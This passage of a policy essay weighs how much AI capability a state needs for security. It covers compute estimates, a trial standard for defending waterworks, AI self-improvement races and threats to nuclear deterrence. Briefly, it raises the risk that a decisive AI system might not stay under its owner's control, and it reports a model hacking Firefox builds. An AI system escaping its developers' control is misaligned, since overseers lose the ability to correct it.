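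Forecasts can also change faster than a legislature can amend a law. Before METR's November report, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could replace a company's human AI researchers before 2029. Five days after the report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought this likely in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Forecasts like these can help an official decide which tests and repair crews to prepare, but a legislature needs firmer support for putting a date in a statute.

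### What a government can learn from its own companies

METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company can hold a lot of evidence, little of which reaches the public. Over 11 weeks, a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, computing and staffing. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that there were redactions and list what it had seen but couldn't describe. The list includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which an official needs to index a level.

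Readers therefore have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

A government can do better because it can compel disclosure. Mowshowitz supports the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Inspectors with security clearance could read the redacted evidence and publish only whether a company's models had crossed a stated threshold, which would reveal very little to competitors. They would need the raw data as well as the company's summary of it. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey that was weak evidence, given its sample and questions.

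### What a government can see of a rival

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that outsiders will struggle to follow a rival's progress in AI. The essay responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who expect states to sabotage any rival that comes close to dominance through AI. The threat of sabotage can keep the peace only if each state knows how close the others are. Chips and data centres are easiest to watch, but better algorithms and data may matter just as much, and satellites can't detect them. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025, partly because its developers had needed much less infrastructure than American companies. A breakthrough might also come faster than analysts can interpret the signs, and a dozen laboratories with several sites each are harder to follow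 than one. More spying would help, but a rival can't easily tell whether a spy is monitoring its progress or stealing its methods.

The usual reply is that large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power. Even private groups track where chips go. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a map of chip imports by country and a study of one of China's largest data centres. A government that knows a rival's largest sites therefore has a fair idea of who could be training a frontier model.

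A count of a rival's chips leaves most of the uncertainty about its AI capability unresolved. Suppose analysts estimate that a rival has 10,000 chips, plus or minus 20 per cent, and that smuggled or rented chips don't widen the range. If the rival's efficiency has risen by between 1.5 and 7.5 times since the analysts last tested its models, its stock is now equivalent to between 12,000 and 90,000 of the same chips at the time of that test. An exact count would narrow this range only to between 15,000 and 75,000.

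Older capabilities also become harder to detect over time. If a dangerous model takes 20,000 chips to train today and the number falls 2.5-fold a year, it will take about 1,300 in three years. Those chips would draw about 1.6 megawatts instead of about 25, so the site could pass for an ordinary factory. The reply about data centres is therefore much stronger for the next frontier model than for a copy of today's.

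Leading Chinese companies release the weights of many of their models, so any government can test them. Bogaart and colleagues report that in Epoch AI's own test, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 hacked six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by working backwards from patches that hadn't yet reached users. The official can treat what the rival's published models can do as its minimum capability and its data centres as a rough guide to the maximum, with any unreleased models somewhere in between.

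### False alarm and false comfort

With a range that wide, the official can err in either direction. A false alarm means wrongly believing that a rival has crossed a line. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which American analysts see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a nationwide cloud service. The United States sabotages the project and China retaliates. In a milder case, the government raises its own level unnecessarily, and the rival sees the build-up and does the same. The opposite error is false comfort, or wrongly believing that a rival is still safely behind. For example, analysts miss a new model design, the government does nothing, and its hospitals are unprotected when they are attacked.

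Reducing missed crossings usually increases false alarms, and vice versa. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of secretly crossing the line in any year. Sensitive analysts detect 90 per cent of crossings but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of years without a crossing. Cautious analysts raise a false alarm in only 1 per cent of those years but detect 60 per cent of crossings.

| In 1,000 such years | Real crossings detected | Real crossings missed | False alarms |
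|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive analysts | 45 | 5 | 95 |
| Cautious analysts | 30 | 20 | about 10 |

Which analysts serve the country better depends on how the government responds to their alarms. Two thirds of the sensitive analysts' alarms are false, so a government that sabotaged a data centre after each one would usually be attacking without cause. If it instead installs patches faster, checks the manual valves and brings forward the next mock attacks, a false alarm leads to some overtime, and the work still protects people from criminals. AI Frontiers also warns of a spiral in which each side strikes first because it expects the other to, and these domestic measures give a rival no reason to expect a strike.

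A functional criterion lets the official guess less. Testers can attack the country's own waterworks with the best available model, including any unreleased domestic model, and see whether the water keeps running. If that model is at least as good at hacking as the rival's, the result is also useful evidence of how the waterworks would hold up against the rival, even if nobody knows much about the rival's data centres. If the rival might have a better model, the mock attacks can start from inside the network, as they do to account for unknown flaws.

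## Limiting the standard to security

A security-only standard has to state both what the country needs and which requests the government will refuse, because an agency can run mock attacks that show the defences of the country's waterworks hold and still ask for more chips afterwards. Here is a trial standard for an unnamed state of 50 million people, with the same 800 waterworks as before.

1. If attackers use AI to strike any three sites at once, no more than 1 per cent of the population shall lose water, electricity or emergency hospital care for longer than 48 hours.
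2. At least 95 per cent of the population shall get these services from sites that have withstood a mock attack in the past 12 months. An untested site counts as unprotected.
3. In finding and repairing software flaws, and in detecting outbreaks of disease, the defenders' models shall be no more than three months behind the best in the world. The standard sets no limit on the state's lag in any other skill.
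4. The state shall be able to run its defenders' models for 90 days on its own territory without help from abroad.
5. An outside body shall review the figures in clauses 2 to 4 every quarter, and at once if a model available to attackers turns half of a secret set of software flaws into working attacks. If the legislature has not renewed the figures after two years, they stay in force, but the state may buy no more chips under this standard.
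6. Under this standard the state does not seek first place in AI, faster growth, market share, influence over other countries' rules, or the ability to disarm a nuclear power. Spending for those purposes needs its own justification and its own budget.

The figures are invented, but a drafter could derive real ones in the same way. Clause 1 mainly protects the cities. One per cent of the population is 500,000 people, so the state fails this clause if it leaves one large waterworks or three medium ones open to attack. Clause 2 covers the smaller places. With two medium sites unprotected, the state could still delay protecting 210 of its 700 small ones.

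The three months in clause 3 come from a subtraction:

permitted lag = months until attackers get the skill − months needed for repairs

If criminals get a new hacking skill six months after the best model has it, and defenders need three months to repair the worst flaws, the defenders' model can be three months behind the best. If repairs take nine months, defenders would need a model with that skill three months before one exists. The state can't buy that, so it would have to repair faster or train crews to restart the pumps by hand. It would have to do the same against a hostile government that has the best model itself.

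For clause 4, essential services in the earlier example need 250 copies of a model. At 30 chips per copy, they need 7,500 chips, or 12,500 if the state expects to lose two in five of its chips.

| Clause | Evidence that the state meets it | A purchase it would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Functions | Timed exercises in which crews lose three sites at once | A third backup for a plant that crews already restart in 12 hours |
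| 2. Coverage | Mock attacks on every large site and a random sample of the others | More monitoring software for a site that has passed |
| 3. Lag | An outside tester's dates for when each model first passed the same secret tests | A national frontier model, if an ally reliably supplies one within three months |
| 4. Reserve | A drill with the foreign links cut, and an inspection of fuel and spare parts | The 12,501st chip |
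| 5. Review | Published results and a vote in the legislature | A five-year chip order that outlasts the figures behind it |
| 6. Stopping | An audit that traces each purchase to one of the first four clauses | A subsidy to win foreign customers for a domestic chatbot |

If an agency that has 9,000 chips asks for 100,000 more, clause 4 supports only 3,500 of them. The agency can still ask the finance ministry to fund the other 96,500 as economic policy, but it can't claim that people would be unsafe without them. The stopping clause is the hardest to enforce, because an auditor sees only what the state buys under the standard. A rival counting data centres would see all 100,000 chips, whichever ministry paid for them. Two rivals could still both meet the standard, because no clause requires either to be ahead of the other.

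### How far "security" stretches

Officials who want more than the standard allows can call almost anything security. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the White House's AI Action Plan, which predicts that the country that builds the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. This prediction combines influence, prosperity and defence in one goal. Anthropic similarly argues that democracies must lead in AI, partly because the leaders can shape the rules and norms that govern it.

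Even people who want the state to do less stretch the meaning of "security". In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue for restraint, a strategy that relies on America's safe position and nuclear deterrent and avoids military commitments abroad. On this view, a gap with a rival matters only if it is large enough to undermine American security. This is close to a sufficiency standard, but the essay also recommends lighter regulation and government-supported investment in data, compute, infrastructure and supply chains, and calls for the United States to strive for global leadership in AI.

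The economic argument applies equally to roads, schools and ports, so it doesn't establish that a state needs more AI in particular, though it has some merit, since a richer country can afford to repair more waterworks. An official can respond to a funding request by asking which clause of the standard the state would fail to meet without the purchase, and whether something cheaper would do. Suppose a ministry wants $20 billion for a chip factory in case an enemy cuts off imports. If chips cost $30,000 each, a complete spare set of 12,500 would cost $375 million. Replacing the spares every four years would cost about $94 million a year, so $20 billion would pay for more than 200 years of spares. The ministry could still justify the factory if it expected a blockade long enough to wear out both the original chips and the spares.

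Influence sometimes affects security. If foreign companies supply the AI that runs a country's power grid, hidden weaknesses in that AI could black out cities. Clause 2 already covers this danger, because a grid whose software has such a weakness should fail a good mock attack. Getting other countries to buy one's own AI is a separate aim that belongs in the trade budget.

### One model for defence and attack

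Clause 3 requires a model that is good at finding flaws, which also makes it useful for attack. In June 2026, CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cited reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive hacking operations, presumably against China and Iran. That same month, the company was giving more critical infrastructure operators access to Mythos Preview so they could repair their software. Even a Chinese analyst who knew about every chip in both programmes couldn't have told from the hardware how much of the effort was defensive.

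A state can partly show its intentions by what it does with the software flaws it finds. A flaw is useful to an attacker only until someone fixes it, so a state that reports one to the software's maintainers gives up a means of attack and helps to protect its rivals too. The drafter could therefore add to clause 3 that defenders must report every flaw they find within 30 days. Reporting wouldn't prove good faith, because a state could find 1,000 flaws and report 950 without anyone outside knowing about the other 50.

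The size of the reserve is also somewhat reassuring. At 30 chips a copy, 12,500 chips can run about 400 copies, far fewer than the 10,000 an attacker was assumed to need to overwhelm another country's defenders in an earlier example. But 400 copies could still do serious damage if skilled attackers used them. The standard can limit the scale of an attack and remove the excuse for one, but it can't make a capable model harmless. A government that wants offensive hacking for deterrence would have to justify it separately, since none of the first four clauses requires it.

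### Protecting allies as well

A state that promises to protect others needs more capability than one that protects only itself, as Wohlstetter pointed out about nuclear forces. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) gives a recent example: in March 2026, President Macron announced that France would enlarge its nuclear arsenal and adopt a policy of "forward deterrence" to strengthen the security of other European states.

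With AI, the extra need can grow more slowly than the number of people protected, because some of the work is shared. Suppose 100 of the state's 250 copies search for flaws in software that everyone uses, and 150 guard particular networks. If the state takes on three allies of its own size, it needs 100 + 4 × 150 = 700 copies, rather than the 1,000 it would need if no work were shared. The reserve would rise from 12,500 chips to 35,000. This increase is large, but it stays limited as long as the standard names the allies and services it covers, which an open promise to protect "the free world" would not do.

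Allies must also be able to rely on the promise. CFR reports that in June the US Commerce Department, citing undefined national security concerns, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models. An ally that depended on those models to meet clause 3 would have failed it when it lost access. The protecting state should therefore either guarantee access in advance or let its allies keep copies of the models on their own territory, although local copies make theft more likely.

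### If only first place is safe

The replies so far rest on the assumption that a state can be behind a rival and still be safe. That may be false if AI becomes able to improve itself. Rhodium Group describes recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, as a spectrum. Developers have used AI for years to write code and run chips more efficiently. Full self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, isn't possible yet but may be close.

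Rhodium Group wrote on 2 December 2026 that the fundamental question for American policy is whether full self-improvement gives the frontrunner a decisive lead or takes effect gradually. Anthropic and many supporters of tight export controls say that the United States has a limited time to use its advantage in compute before full self-improvement arrives. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, and others regard self-improvement as another step in normal development, and think tighter controls would only make China self-reliant sooner. Anthropic and Nvidia each have a commercial interest in their answer. The idea of a decisive lead already affects policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Biden administration's export controls came partly from a belief that the first country to reach AI of general human ability would gain irreversible dominance.

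In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the strongest case that a state needs to lead in AI. He argues that once AI can do the work of billions of scientists, a century of military progress could take less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could be as decisive. If AI improves fast enough, he thinks a lead of months might be enough, even against a country with nuclear weapons. On these premises, only the leading state has enough AI, however well the others defend their waterworks.

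If military technology advances ten times as fast as before, a two-year lead equals 20 years of ordinary progress, as in his comparison with the Gulf War. The three-month lag that Raschka measured in December would equal only two and a half years. For three months to equal 20 years, technology would have to advance 80 times as fast as before. The objection depends on how much progress speeds up and whether the lead grows with it.

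In a simple model of what makes a lead grow, a rival follows the same path as the leader, three months behind, and the first doubling of ability takes six months. Each later doubling could take a quarter less time than the one before, the same time, or a third more.

| Months since the start | Leader's advantage if doublings get faster | If they keep the same pace | If they get slower |
|---|---|---|---|
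| 6 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 18 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 21 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 23 | 28 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

In the first case a three-month lead becomes overwhelming, even though the rival is never more than three months behind. The formula gives infinite ability at month 24, so progress must slow before then, but nobody knows when. The model also treats "ability" as one quantity, so it overstates how uniform the leader's advantage would be.

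### Reasons the lead might not last

Arbel and Tokson expect something like the third case. They argue that diminishing returns are normal in technology and that, under the scaling laws, each further improvement requires multiplying the compute rather than adding a fixed amount. They expect hardware, industry and electricity to become the limits. China would do well on electricity, since by Aschenbrenner's own account it has built about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

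The evidence so far is mixed. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has about doubled in speed, which counts against a general slowdown but doesn't show that the pace will double again. *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) still treats the arrival of self-improvement in 2027 as an open question.

Arbel and Tokson also argue that AI knowledge leaks. OpenAI kept quiet about how it built o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, but the release of o1 in September 2024 showed competitors that the method worked. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips, but those technologies depend on factories and on skills that engineers learn by practice, while AI methods spread through papers, public services and staff who change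 jobs.

The example of o1 is less reassuring about self-improvement. Competitors learned from o1's public release, but they would have much less to learn from if a developer used a self-improving model only internally. Spies might still steal the model. Chinese developers are also working towards self-improvement. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". If they succeed soon after the Americans, the leader's advantage will depend on whether progress speeds up as sharply as in the first case.

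As with drones, most advantages in software take time to become advantages in war. Ariel Levite and Athanasios Platias, writing for CFIR, a Greek foreign-policy council, point out that AI may help design a better submarine but can't instantly build the shipyard.

The most awkward problem for the objection is control of the AI. Bauschard asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, alliances and armies, anyone should assume that the United States will still control it. Arbel and Tokson call it reckless to deploy superintelligence before developers can reliably make it do what people intend. A more decisive system would also be more dangerous to its owner if it went wrong, so even leading in AI might not be enough.

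Trying to be first can also provoke the attack that the state fears. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), compares two cases. The trailing country has little reason to attack the leader's data centres if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but it may prefer war now to defeat later if they arrive abruptly and bring a decisive advantage. For example, if it rated defeat as a loss of 100 and a war of sabotage as a loss of 30, it would attack once it thought the leader had more than a 30 per cent chance of achieving dominance. A leader that announces a race for dominance raises its rival's estimate of that chance.

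A state that accepts the objection also has almost no time for safety. As a first step towards the speed limits that Amodei wants, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly short. He supposes, optimistically, that AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off. Six pauses of 14 days come to 84 days, nearly all of the 93-day lead on Raschka's measure. The actual delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with the previous model. But if second place meant subjugation, a government might refuse even a shorter delay.

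### How nuclear weapons limit an AI lead

A country with far better technology than another may still be unable to control that country. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast that second-strike capability limits what any AI lead can achieve. Winter-Levy said the United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but can do little to coerce North Korea on matters it cares about. Lonergan and Jensen also base their case for restraint on nuclear deterrence, arguing that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat, in part because the United States has a nuclear deterrent.

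To remove the limit that a rival's nuclear weapons impose, a state would have to destroy them all at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or stop the missiles in flight. Submarines are the biggest obstacle to destroying them all. They are hard to find because seawater blocks radar, and oceans are getting noisier while submarines are getting quieter. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. If a rival had ten submarines at sea and AI gave an attacker a 90 per cent chance of locating each, independently of the others, the chance of locating all ten would be about 35 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of locating all ten, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance for each.

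AI should make it easier to find mobile launchers, the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles, because it can search huge numbers of satellite images. But the defender can respond with netting over roads, decoys and faster trucks, none of which requires advanced AI.

The command networks are harder to judge. AI-assisted hacking might delay an order to retaliate, but an attacker can't test its software on the real networks without risking discovery, and states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. Missile defence remains very expensive. Winter-Levy cited a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

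Arbel and Tokson add that many Chinese nuclear systems aren't on networks hackers could reach. They also ask what "winning" would mean. They think a country could make a military lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. A government that wants to be first in AI for safety should have to explain which of these it intends.

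The limit doesn't protect against criminal groups, which have no reason to fear nuclear-armed submarines, so the trial standard still needs its first four clauses. A state without nuclear weapons has to rely on an ally's, and the argument gives it an uncomfortable reason to want its own. Even between nuclear powers, the limit applies only to matters important enough to make a nuclear threat believable.

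### How AI could weaken the deterrent

Lalwani and Winter-Levy allow for an exception if AI advances faster than rivals can adapt. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues in detail that this could happen by the mid-2030s. Pimpale contends that cost has always been the main obstacle to disarming a nuclear power, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by doing most of the design, testing and paperwork. Radar satellites could then look for the faint wakes of submarines and follow trucks on land, underwater drones could track what the satellites found, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could stop the missiles that survived. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to attack.

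The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to counter each dollar the other spends. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so defence costs ten times as much as attack. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, defence becomes cheaper than attack.

That example assumes one interceptor for each missile. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* puts the success rate of America's 44 existing interceptors at 55 per cent each. At that rate, an attacker wanting a 95 per cent chance of stopping all of 30 surviving missiles would need about eight interceptors per missile, which would cost $800,000 at the lower price. Most interceptors in orbit are also over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. If one in ten is within reach, the cost rises to $8 million per missile, which again makes the missile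 cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop it.

But the defender also loses missiles in the first strike. If the strike destroys nine in ten, the defender has to build ten missiles, for $10 million, to have one left. On these assumptions, the two sides spend the same amount when the strike destroys seven missiles in eight. Decoys would favour the defender, while more accurate interceptors would favour the attacker. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the strike. Missile defence therefore helps to disarm a rival mainly when most of the rival's weapons are already vulnerable, so the question is again whether submarines are vulnerable.

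Pimpale thinks the most feasible attack would come without warning in peacetime, when trucks are in their garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. If three are at sea instead of ten, an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of locating each has a 73 per cent chance of locating all of them. The defender can undo much of the attacker's advantage by sending more submarines on patrol, but this increases running costs and wear.

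The longer essay estimates that a country would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead to build such a force. Whether the rival has time to respond depends on another subtraction:

window of danger = months to notice + months to respond − months to build

If the attacker needs 36 months, and the defender notices after 12 and responds in 18, the defender is ready six months before the attacker. If AI cuts the attacker's time to 24 months, the deterrent might fail during the six months before the defender is ready. Large satellite networks are visible, but Pimpale suggests that an attacker could disguise one as, say, a data centre in space. Winter-Levy worries more about improvements in how AI interprets intelligence that a state already collects. A rival might not notice these improvements at all.

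States may also act on the fear of such an attack long before anyone could carry it out. Horowitz (2026) finds that nuclear states with more confidence in their second strike seem less likely to adopt AI in ways that could let a conflict escalate at machine speed. This further supports the last item in the trial standard's stopping clause, because a state that tries to make its rival's deterrent vulnerable may push the rival to give machines more control over that deterrent.

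### Facts that would decide the matter

Several facts would show whether a state can safely stop short of first place.

| Fact to establish | Second place can be enough if | First place matters more if |
|---|---|---|
| Time between model generations | It stays steady or lengthens | It keeps shrinking |
| Time rivals take to match a breakthrough | It stays at a few months | It grows with each generation |
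| Time from a design to weapons in quantity | It takes years and satellites can see it | It takes months, or software is enough |
| Tracking of submarines at sea | Some always escape | An attacker can follow all of them at once |
| Control of the most advanced AI | Its developer can't rely on it | It does what its owner intends |

In late 2026, the first row favours the view that a state must be in first place more than it did before, because progress has sped up. The second and third rows still favour the view that a state can be behind and safe. On the fourth, there is no public evidence that anyone can track every submarine, but Pruet and colleagues show how quickly that could change. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of ordinary progress by 2040, while the United States would still be introducing submarines planned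 for the ordinary pace. No such breakthrough has been confirmed, and Pruet and colleagues regard AI's effect on science as deeply uncertain.

A drafter can deal with this uncertainty in the review clause. The government should reconsider whether the deterrent still protects the country if the outside body finds that two successive generations of models each took much less time than the one before, or that an attacker could track most submarines on patrol. RAND recommends a similar approach on a larger scale in its "Freedom of Action" strategy. As Clark (2026) summarises it in *Import AI 473*, the United States would spend money now to keep its options open because nobody knows how the path to superintelligence will go.

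A nuclear state could respond well to such a finding without racing to be first in AI. It could put more submarines to sea, search its command networks for flaws that AI could exploit, and keep its lines of communication with rivals open. Lalwani recommends the last two whatever happens with AI. These steps cost far less than becoming first, a position only one state can hold, and several states can take them at once.

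An agreement to stay short of full self-improvement would address the danger more directly. Aschenbrenner thinks such an agreement would be too unstable, because each side would gain so much by breaking it, and neither side can easily verify what happens inside the other's data centres. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump said that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI. China's record of the meeting adds little detail, so a drafter can't yet rely on that announcement to relax any clause.
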